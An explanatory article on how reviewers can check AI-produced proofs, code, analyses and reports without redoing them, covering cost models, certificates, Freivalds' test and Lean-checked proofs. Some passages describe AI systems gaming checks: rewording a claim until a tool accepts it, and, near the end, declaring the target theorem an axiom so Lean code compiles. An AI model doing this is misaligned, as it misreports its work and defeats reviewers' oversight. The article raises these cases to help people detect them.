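# Making AI work checkable: outputs whose assumptions, evidence and checks let a reviewer verify them without redoing the work

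## What it takes to check work without redoing it

AI systems now produce many kinds of finished work, including mathematical proofs, computer programs, tables of facts, data analyses, and drafts of letters and reports. Before anyone uses such a *deliverable*, a *reviewer*, who may be a person or another program, has to decide whether to accept it. Redoing the task from scratch usually leads to a sound decision but saves no time, while skimming and approving the work saves nearly all the time but catches few mistakes. In several techniques, the AI system delivers its answer with material that helps the reviewer check it, such as a proof that a program can read, a set of tests, the passages a fact came from, or a list of assumptions. These techniques are meant to reduce the *verification effort*, the time and skill the reviewer needs to reach a justified verdict, compared with redoing the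 work.

Husain (2026), in *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell*, describes commercial products whose outputs are hard to check. A company's data assistant answers a question about last quarter's net revenue with a single figure, $4.21 million, and the only way to check it is to run the analysis again. Another tool reads an injured worker's medical records and writes an expert report of fifty pages or more. The doctor accountable for the report has to check each claim against the records, which can take as long as writing the report. Skimming is an understandable response. In software, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a reviewer who skims a code change is weighing effort against benefit, because reading every changed branch, working out the intended behaviour and running the tests takes far more effort than clicking "approve".

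### When checking is cheaper than producing

For some tasks, finding an answer is slow but confirming it is fast. A standard example from computer science is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take an exponentially long search, but confirming one only requires looking at each link once. The colouring acts as a *certificate*, extra data that lets a simple procedure confirm the answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, compare this to asking an AI system whether a maze has a way through. If the system only answers "yes", the person must solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If it also highlights a route, the person can follow it to the exit, and the effort depends only on the length of the route.

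This advantage is easily lost. If a highlighted route runs into a wall, the reviewer learns only that this route fails, since another may exist. The check can confirm that a route works but can't show that none does. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit hardly helps, and Fok and Weld conjecture that the person would need the shortest routes to all three. Some questions have no answer to check when they are asked. For example, whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on chance and on facts that nobody has.

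Reviewers also have trouble noticing missing material, because they work from what is on the page. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI review systems on them. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. Seven is a small number, and the reviewers were all AI systems, but the result fits the general difficulty of noticing what is missing.

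### Comparing the costs

Let R be the cost of redoing the task and V the cost of a check. Let p be the probability that the deliverable contains an error, d the *error detection rate* (the share of wrong deliverables that the reviewer rejects), F the cost of fixing an error once found, and L the loss from an error that gets through. Redoing costs R. Checking costs, on average,

V + p·d·F + p·(1−d)·L.

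The figures below are invented. Redoing a deliverable takes 60 minutes, checking it takes 10 minutes, one deliverable in ten is wrong, and fixing a wrong one takes 60 minutes.

| Loss from a missed error (L) | What the reviewer does | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Checks, catches 80% | 20.8 |
| 300 | Checks, catches 40% | 30.4 |
| 300 | Approves unread | 30.0 |
| 3,000 | Checks, catches 80% | 74.8 |
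| 3,000 | Approves unread | 300.0 |
| Either | Redoes the task | 60.0 |

At the lower stakes, the good check is clearly the best option. The poor check is slightly worse than approving the work unread, because checking is better than that only when V is less than p·d·(L−F), which is 9.6 minutes here. At the higher stakes, even the good check is worse than redoing the work, and the reviewer would have to catch just over 85% of errors for checking to match redoing.

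The formula ignores false alarms and assumes that redone work contains no errors. A reviewer who wrongly rejected a tenth of the sound deliverables, and redid each of them, would spend an average of 5.4 more minutes per deliverable. Assuming that redone work is error-free can reverse a result. If one redone task in a hundred also contains an error that wastes 3,000 minutes, redoing takes an average of 90 minutes, including the time lost to errors, and the good check, with its occasional faulty fixes, takes about 77. People do make errors when they do the work themselves. In an experiment discussed in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), management consultants working without AI got the answer right 84.5% of the time.

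*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, provides real values for R and V. It tested the models of that year on professional tasks from 44 occupations. On its core set of 220 tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 to assess a model's version. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster than the expert, but the speedup fell to 1.12 times once an expert reviewed each output and redid the task whenever the model's version was not better than the human one. With the weaker GPT-4o, the same procedure was slower than working without the model. These models are now old, but a better model does not remove the 109 minutes of review. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every output this slowly, even an instant and flawless model could speed the work up only about 3.7 times. *GDPval* provides no value for L because, as Patwardhan and colleagues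 acknowledge, its analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

The detection rate depends on how long the reviewer looks, and a sensible reviewer looks longer when errors are more likely or more serious. Lijo models a reviewer whose chance of finding an error rises with time but with diminishing returns. Suppose a flaw takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to put right if missed. The reviewer who minimises total expected time then misses errors in 5/(600−10), or about 0.85%, of deliverables, whether the AI errs 5% of the time or 30%. A more accurate AI shortens the checking but doesn't reduce the errors in the final work until its own error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking stops being worthwhile. Halving the time it takes to find a flaw halves the share of deliverables with missed errors. The exact result depends on the assumed shape of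 the detection curve, but it is still a good argument for spending effort on checkability as well as on accuracy.

A reviewer who thinks the AI is better than it is will check too little. Lijo tested this by having an AI model review financial briefs containing nine figures each, with a tool for looking up the true values. The instructions told the model to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours lost. A wrong figure appeared in 30% of the drafts. When told this rate, the model let no wrong figure through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of briefs went out with an error. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of expected losses. The test used one model following time values written into its prompt, so it is weak evidence about people.

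Careless approval can result from rational choice as well as misplaced trust. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a fully rational worker who chooses between doing a task, delegating it to an AI, and delegating it and then checking the result. In the model, very small differences in checking ability can change which option is best, and a worker who is poor at finding errors may do best, by that worker's own reckoning, to delegate without checking. Skill at a task also doesn't guarantee skill at checking it. In *Who Should Verify?* (2026), two language models each answered 803 of the same 1,000 questions correctly, but when they reviewed a third model's answers, one ended with 51 more correct answers than the other. V can also be larger than the time spent checking, because checking one output delays everything else waiting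 for the same person (*Queue & AI*, 2026).

### Claim, artefact and verdict

The comparison so far has assumed that the check tests what the reviewer cares about. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) separates three objects in any check by a tool. The *claim* is what the author states, in words, formulas or tables. The *artefact* is what runs, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The *verdict* is the tool's output, such as "proof accepted", "p < 0.05" or "converged".

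A well-tested tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but not the step from claim to artefact. The difference between what the author claims and what the check tested is the *fidelity gap*. Suppose a paper states that its analysis covers all participants and corrects for multiple comparisons, but the script drops some participants and makes no correction. The p-value is correct for the analysis the script ran, but it doesn't support the paper's claim. Similarly, a program can pass all its tests without doing what the customer asked for, and a proof checker such as Lean can accept a theorem that differs in one detail from the one the mathematician intended.

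In AI-written artefacts, the fidelity gap can arise when the only measure of success is that the tool accepts the artefact. The AI system can then keep revising its translation of the claim until the tool accepts it, even if the revisions change the claim. Running more tools does not help if they all start from the same misreading. A claim can also be ambiguous. For example, "The largest value is 0.37" may be false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded, and only the author can settle which was meant. Eigner and colleagues propose a four-stage framework for checking AI-produced results, including a stage that audits the fidelity gap.

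They also distinguish two degrees of fidelity. An artefact is faithful to the statement if it establishes the same claim, with the same objects, conditions and quantities. It is faithful to the argument if it also follows the author's steps. A reviewer needs the first to check whether a result is true, and both to check whether a particular derivation is sound. A reviewer who reads only the verdict has a detection rate of zero for errors in the fidelity gap, however good the tool is.

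### Explanations that let a person verify

When the reviewer is a person and no tool can do the checking, an obvious remedy is to have the AI explain itself. Researchers in explainable AI have tried this in many experiments, hoping for *complementary performance*, where person and AI together do better than either alone. The explanations usually show which words or factors weighed most in the AI's recommendation. Results have been mixed. Fok and Weld argue that this is because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning.

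Their two examples both use highlighted text. In the first, an AI system is asked where Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives the birthplace, so the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. In the second, the system is asked whether a film review is favourable. It answers "positive" and highlights several phrases of real praise, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show how the system reached its answer, but they make the wrong answer look better. A poor explanation of a right answer is also of little use, because a reader who spots the flaw still has to solve the problem from scratch.

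Even a weak AI can help when a person can verify its answers. Suppose a person classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI only 10%. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, and classifies the remaining images alone, their joint accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

As evidence, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanations did not enable verification and the team of person and AI did not outperform both of its members. In three more, the explanations did not enable verification but the team did outperform both. It also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The explanations enabled verification in only the remaining five, which include maze solving, trivia questions and questions answered from Wikipedia, and in all five the team outperformed both members. However, Fok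 and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known. The five tasks also all have a definite answer that a person can recognise, so the table cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the task. Fok and Weld themselves hold that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

Later work mostly supports them. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's written justification helps a rater tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases that were easy and hard to judge without the justification. More accurate models tended to score lower on this measure, mainly because of their wrong answers. Rewording the justifications did not help, but adding new information did, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at a mathematics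 problem or an outside fact-check. Most of the raters were themselves language models. In a smaller test, 19 students judged mathematics answers correctly 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. That difference, about four judgements in 152, is not evidence that the justifications harmed or helped.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reports a conflicting result. It reanalyses an experiment on spotting deceptive texts, the kind of task that Fok and Weld class as unverifiable, and finds that all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. The reanalysis compares people with and without an explanation, while Fok and Weld ask whether the person and AI together beat the AI alone. They accept that explanations often pass the first test, which is easier. Little seems to have changed on the harder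 test, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) still calls complementary performance elusive. But the easier test also matters wherever a person has to make the decision.

### Measuring whether a review worked

Judging a review takes four measurements. The first two are the error detection rate and the rate of wrongful rejections. The detection rate means little on its own, because a reviewer who rejected everything would detect every error. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, but nobody counted how many sound passages it flagged, so its usefulness to an editor is unknown.

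In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, the experts caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct outputs. If those rates held for 100 deliverables of which ten were wrong, the reviewer would catch four or five of the wrong ones and reject nine correct ones, so about two-thirds of the rejections would be mistaken.

The third measurement is time, since a high detection rate may only mean that the reviewer redid the task. The fourth compares how often people accept the AI's output with how often it is right. If they accept it far more often than it is right, this shows *over-reliance*, or accepting outputs they should have rejected. Matching rates don't rule out over-reliance, because a reviewer can accept 90% of the outputs of a system that is right 90% of the time and still accept all the wrong ones. Overall accuracy can also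 hide over-reliance since, as Zhu and colleagues note, someone who blindly accepts everything from such a system scores 90%.

Fok and Weld object to judging reliance on AI by outcomes. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even on the rare occasion when it turns out wrong. This is a fair point about blame, but the missed error still has consequences, and the detection rate accounts for it.

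Many studies also ask people how much they trust the system or how confident they feel. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that these ratings do not show whether people rely on AI when they should. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so even the better measures provide little evidence about professionals. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) measures trust with a questionnaire and reliance separately, by acceptance rate.

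*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows that people's reliance on an AI assistant can fail to track its accuracy. Students discussed four questions with an assistant that argued for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. On a fifth question, which the students had answered correctly and with great confidence, it always argued for the wrong answer. Students who had learned the correct answer after each conversation gave way to the previously reliable assistant 67% of the time and to the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The students' ratings of the assistant's reliability did not differ significantly with its record either, although their ratings of its deceptiveness did. The students' confidence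 also failed to track their own accuracy. It averaged 81% after the first four conversations, when their accuracy was 54%, and 81% after the last, when their accuracy was 71%. The researchers had picked questions on which students were confidently right or confidently wrong, which widens the gap between confidence and accuracy, but if confidence were a useful measure of accuracy, it would still have risen when accuracy did.

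People's accounts of their own checking have similar limits. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI tool for literature reviews said they had high trust in its unchecked output, but it does not treat this as evidence that they would skip checking. People can also notice a fault without acting on it. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed more with planted errors than with correct outputs, yet they revised their own ratings about as often in both cases, 21% of the time after seeing an error and 17% after seeing a correct output. Time savings also need to be measured rather than self-reported. Lijo notes that software developers in one trial misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

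## Answers that carry a certificate: the Jacobian counterexample and older algorithms

In July 2026 an AI model settled an algebra question that had been open since 1939, and people had confirmed its answer by the next morning. The answer is three formulas and three points. Anyone who can differentiate a polynomial can check it without knowing how the model found it.

The *Jacobian conjecture* concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of n numbers into another list of n numbers by adding, subtracting and multiplying. The *Jacobian determinant*, computed from the derivatives of the map's formulas, measures roughly how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. Where it isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so a person who knows roughly where the input was can recover it from the output. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number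 everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first one completely. This is easy to prove with one variable, because a polynomial whose slope is constant and nonzero is a straight line, such as y = 2x + 1, and x = (y − 1)/2 undoes it.

Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables on 19 July and credited Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The map sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

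- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

### Checking the counterexample

The reviewer first differentiates each formula with respect to each variable, which gives a three-by-three grid of expressions. When the reviewer expands the grid's determinant, every term that contains a variable cancels and only −2 remains. At the point (0, 0, 0), the rows of the grid are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), so the reviewer can work out the determinant by eye. The conjecture requires a constant determinant everywhere, so checking one point isn't enough, but ordinary algebra software can do the full expansion. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* provides Mathematica code for it.

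The reviewer then evaluates the map at (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). At the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second gives −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map also sends the other two points to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send that one output back to three inputs, which no map can do. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions, and in every higher dimension too, because one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged.

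The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls this an extremely quick verification but thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. The map's three formulas have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have degree up to 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them have to vanish. The three formulas have at most 120 coefficients each, so a search could adjust only 360 coefficients to meet those 1,329 conditions.

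There is still a small risk that the software tests something slightly different from the conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, removed much of this risk by using Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs. They proved that the nine expressions are the derivatives of the map, that the determinant is −2 everywhere, and that no polynomial inverse exists. Some versions of the conjecture require a determinant of exactly 1, so they also multiplied the first formula by −1/2 and showed that the result is still a counterexample.

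None of this explains why the map works. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Akhil Mathew, the mathematician whom Alpöge credits with suggesting the problem, says that one can check the result but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Others supplied an explanation within days. In Tao's version, the map is a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, and a typical cubic has three linear factors. Any of the three can be the linear polynomial, with the other two multiplied to form the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same output. The map is still invertible locally because a small change to the input leaves it clear which factor is which.

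The explanation was also useful for finding new counterexamples. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) starts from a related geometric account and constructs new ones in four and five dimensions, several of which are not the original map with extra variables attached. A mathematician who wants to build on the result therefore needs the explanation, even though a reviewer who only needs to know whether the conjecture is true can ignore it.

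### A counterexample that needed expert readers

Two months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had announced that one of its internal models had disproved another famous conjecture, on the *unit distance problem*. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 such pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives slightly more, and conjectured that the number of pairs is always at most n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n grows. The model proved that, for some fixed δ greater than zero and infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) such pairs.

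This is also a counterexample, but nobody can check it by counting pairs, because the conjecture concerns what happens as n grows without limit and no finite set of points can contradict it. The reviewer has to follow a proof that suitable sets exist at ever larger sizes, and the proof relies on advanced algebraic number theory. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) works out one explicit case in which δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n^δ reaches 2 only when n has some 5 × 10³⁶ digits. According to OpenAI, a refinement by the mathematician Will Sawin raises δ to 0.014, but the claim still needs a proof.

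*Remarks on the Disproof*, by nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI, gives a shortened version of the proof and comments on it. Some of the nine checked the proof in more depth than others. OpenAI staff asked Daniel Litt to check it because Litt knew the relevant number theory, and Litt was soon convinced. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, lacked the background to assess it in detail. Victor Wang thought that checking went fairly smoothly because the argument fits in a few pages for a reader with graduate-level number theory, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one.

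Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the experts who checked the AI proof had spent a similar amount of time looking for a counterexample, they would have found one. If so, checking the proof took them about as much effort as doing the work themselves would have. The proof was still valuable, because without it nobody would have had a reason to bring these experts together to look. Wood also expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. That is a real danger when reviewers check an argument by reading it, but persuasive writing can't change the value of a determinant. A proof that a computer can check offers similar protection, though it can be long. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the unit distance proof that takes 14,831 lines and assumes two earlier theorems.

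### Programs that check other programs

Computer scientists were working on checkable answers long before language models existed. Testing a program shows that it works on the inputs tried, and proving it correct for every input is often hard. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a third option, *program checking*, which determines only whether the program's output on the current input is correct.

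Their checker can run the suspect program on other inputs and make random choices. With high probability, it must accept if the program is correct on all inputs and reject if the output being checked is wrong. If that output is right but the program fails elsewhere, either verdict is allowed. The checker's own work should also take less time than solving the problem, so that it can't be a second solver that might share the first one's bugs.

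One of their examples concerns two networks that may be the same apart from the names of their points. If the program outputs "the same", the checker runs it on further pairs of networks to find a matching between the points, then compares the links directly. If the program outputs "different", there is no matching to inspect, so the checker picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles the names of its points, and runs the program to test whether the result is the same as the first network. If the two original networks differ, a correct program will always output "the same" when the first was picked and "different" when the second was. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about which was picked, so the program has only an even chance of giving the output that fits the pick. The probability of it doing so twenty times in a row is then below one in a million.

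### Freivalds' test

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds had already used randomness to check the product of two matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B by the school method takes n³ multiplications. To check a claimed product C, the reviewer picks a list r of n random zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the final list with C times r. If C is correct, the two lists always match.

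Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a program returns (19, 22) and (43, 51). For r = (1, 1), the reviewer adds across the rows of B to get (11, 15). Multiplying A by this gives 11 + 30 = 41 and 33 + 60 = 93. The rows of C add up to 41 and 94, so C is wrong. There are only four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
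|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

The test misses this error half the time, and it misses no error more often than that. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of D times r is then d times r_j, plus terms that do not depend on r_j. With the rest of r fixed, switching r_j from 0 to 1 changes this sum by d, so at least one of the two values makes it nonzero and exposes the error. After 20 independent rounds, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

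Each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes about 3n² steps. For n = 1,000, 20 rounds take about 60 million steps, compared with a billion multiplications for redoing the product. For n below about 60, redoing the product takes fewer steps than 20 rounds. The guarantee also requires that whoever produces C does not know r in advance. A program that received r = (1, 0) in advance could put any values in the second column and still pass the check.

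A reviewer could also check the Jacobian determinant using random numbers instead of algebra, by picking each of x, y and z at random from 18 million whole numbers and computing the determinant exactly at that point. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18, so if it were not −2 everywhere, the chance of getting −2 anyway would be at most one in a million.

### Algorithms that supply their own certificates

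Freivalds' test needs only the program's answer. For many other problems, checking is much easier if the program also returns a certificate. A *certifying algorithm* returns one for every input. In *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (2011), Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues describe a user who supplies an input x, receives an output y and a certificate w, and checks that w shows y to be correct. In *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn traces the name to a 2003 paper by Kratsch, McConnell, Mehlhorn and Spinrad, and adds the essential condition that the check must reject every certificate for a wrong output.

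A standard example is the planarity test in LEDA, a software library of algorithms for networks and geometry. A network is planar if one can draw it on paper without links crossing. A bare "yes" or "no" for a network with thousands of points would be very hard to check. *An Implementation of the Hopcroft and Tarjan Planarity Test and Embedding Algorithm*, by Mehlhorn, Mutzel and Näher, describes a program that returns evidence with both answers.

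With a "yes", it returns the order of the links around each point in the drawing. The checker uses these orders to trace and count the regions between the links. For a network all in one piece, the drawing has no crossings exactly when the number of points, minus the number of links, plus the number of regions, equals 2.

When the program answers "no", it also returns a part of the network that cannot be drawn without crossings. This part is either five points that all connect to one another or two groups of three points in which each point connects to all three in the other group. The connections may pass through intermediate points. The checker confirms that every link is present in the network and that the links form one of these patterns. The five-point pattern cannot be drawn without crossings because it has ten links, and a network of n points (three or more) that can be drawn that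 way has at most 3n − 6 links, which is nine for n = 5.

Kazimierz Kuratowski proved in 1930 that every non-planar network contains one of the two patterns, so a correct program can always find a certificate. The reviewer needs only the simpler fact that neither pattern is planar, and doesn't have to know the theorem or understand the complicated planarity algorithm. If a bug makes the algorithm return a wrong answer, the certificate fails the check. The checker could also have bugs, but it is a much simpler program to examine.

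### When there is no short certificate

Planarity is unusual in that both answers have short certificates. Often only one does, and "no solution exists" tends to be the harder answer to certify. For example, if two colours are not enough to colour a network so that connected points differ, the network contains a closed loop with an odd number of points, and anyone can check that two colours can't alternate around it. With three colours, a valid colouring is still easy to check, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every network that can't be coloured. The Jacobian conjecture in two dimensions, which Gao notes is still open, is similar. A single map could refute it, but if it is true, no list of well-behaved maps can prove it. Mathematicians have verified it for all maps of degree up to 100.

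Even when a "no" has a certificate, the certificate may be far too long to read. In the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, the question is whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The certificate for 7,824 is a list of colours that takes up less than a kilobyte, and a simple program can check every triple against it. For 7,825, their software had to rule out every possible colouring. It recorded the proof as small logical steps that another program could check, and this record took up almost 200 terabytes. They compressed it to 68 gigabytes, from which others can regenerate the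 full proof.

No person can read a proof of that size, but people can read the checking program and the translation of the puzzle into logic. For each triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, the translation has one rule that at least one number is red and another that at least one is blue. If the translation left out a triple or added one that didn't belong, the checking program could still accept the 200-terabyte proof, because it tests only whether the steps follow from the rules it receives.

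## Machine-checked proofs: OpenAI's 2026 mathematics releases

Isabelle, which confirmed the Jacobian counterexample, is a *proof assistant*, a program for writing formal proofs and checking every step. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as a programming language for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called *formalisation*.

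In Lean, a theorem's statement is a *type*, like "whole number" or "text" in other programming languages, and a proof is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Lean rejects any other input to that function as a type error, just as it would reject multiplying a number by a word. Lean's *kernel* does this checking. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the kernel as a small trusted program that checks untrusted proofs. The check is the same whether a proof comes from a person, a search procedure or a language model.

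The reviewer must still trust four things. The kernel must not have a bug that lets a false proof through. The *axioms*, which a proof may use without justification, must be acceptable. The definitions must be the usual ones, because a theorem about prime numbers is worthless if the file defines them wrongly. The formal statement must express the theorem the reviewer cares about.

Lean proofs normally use at most three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another makes equivalent objects equal once they are grouped together, and the third lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, considers whether Lean's logic is as safe as the set theory most mathematicians know. Hales cites B. Werner, who showed in 1997 that one can translate set theory into a logic of Lean's kind,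 and a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore produce one in the strengthened set theory.

Most Lean projects take their definitions from Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors. Formalisation used to be too slow for routine checking. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days and is 13 million lines long.

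### From ten results to 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a manuscript, a walkthrough of the model's reasoning and a Lean proof. The model supplied the mathematical arguments, and people helped to write the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*. The manuscripts run to 249 pages, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reviewer checking the translation into Lean has only twelve Lean statements to read. An index file lists each statement with its location and the axioms it uses. It gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

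On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company says each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and promises to add formalisations as it obtains them.

Two published figures for the share of formalised work count different things. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the top-line results, or about 156 of 372, had a complete Lean certificate four days after the release. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, blog post, 12 November 2026) reports that around 45% of the papers, or about 325 of 722, came with some Lean code. One problem can have several papers, and "some Lean code" may cover only an intermediate step. Neither figure shows how often the Lean theorem is the same as the one in the paper, and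 Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that they match.

The first withdrawals came within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. By 10 October, 14 more proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These counts are a minimum, since few people could have read much of the collection in four days.

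OpenAI had warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This fits the warning but is very weak evidence that formalisation keeps errors out, because the three withdrawals came from a single error and a randomly chosen paper would have had about a 55% chance of lacking Lean code.

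### Four tests for a Lean proof

The Xena post recommends four tests for a paper with Lean code: the Lean statement should match the theorem in the paper, the code should compile, the proof should use only accepted axioms, and a second kernel should accept the proof. The post disagrees both with people who conclude that any paper with Lean code must be correct and with those who conclude that the code proves very little because Lean has had bugs and AI systems look for loopholes. It adds that nobody had run the four tests systematically on the October release, although it gives no reason to expect failures.

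Checking that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem is the test that most needs a person. The post gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but no proof of it can compile. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous because a proof can compile. If the statement also required a, b and c to be the same positive number, the proof would be trivial, because 2aⁿ never equals aⁿ.

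A Lean expert can spot such slips quickly in a short statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Stating the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, in Lean takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the post's writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

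According to the post, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition on the list were wrong, the list would probably leave out a real group, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof doesn't rule out that mistake.

Of the 290 theorems in the October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

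The code also has to compile, because Lean only checks the proofs when it does. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author ran it in an isolated environment, since unfamiliar code could delete files. The author soon ran out of memory, and refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled. A reviewer's own computer may therefore be unable to check a very large proof, even though the check is automatic.

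Lean code can compile without proving the theorem it states. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or declare any statement an axiom. An AI system could add the desired theorem as an axiom and prove it in one line. Reviewers can check for this quickly by running a Lean command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on.

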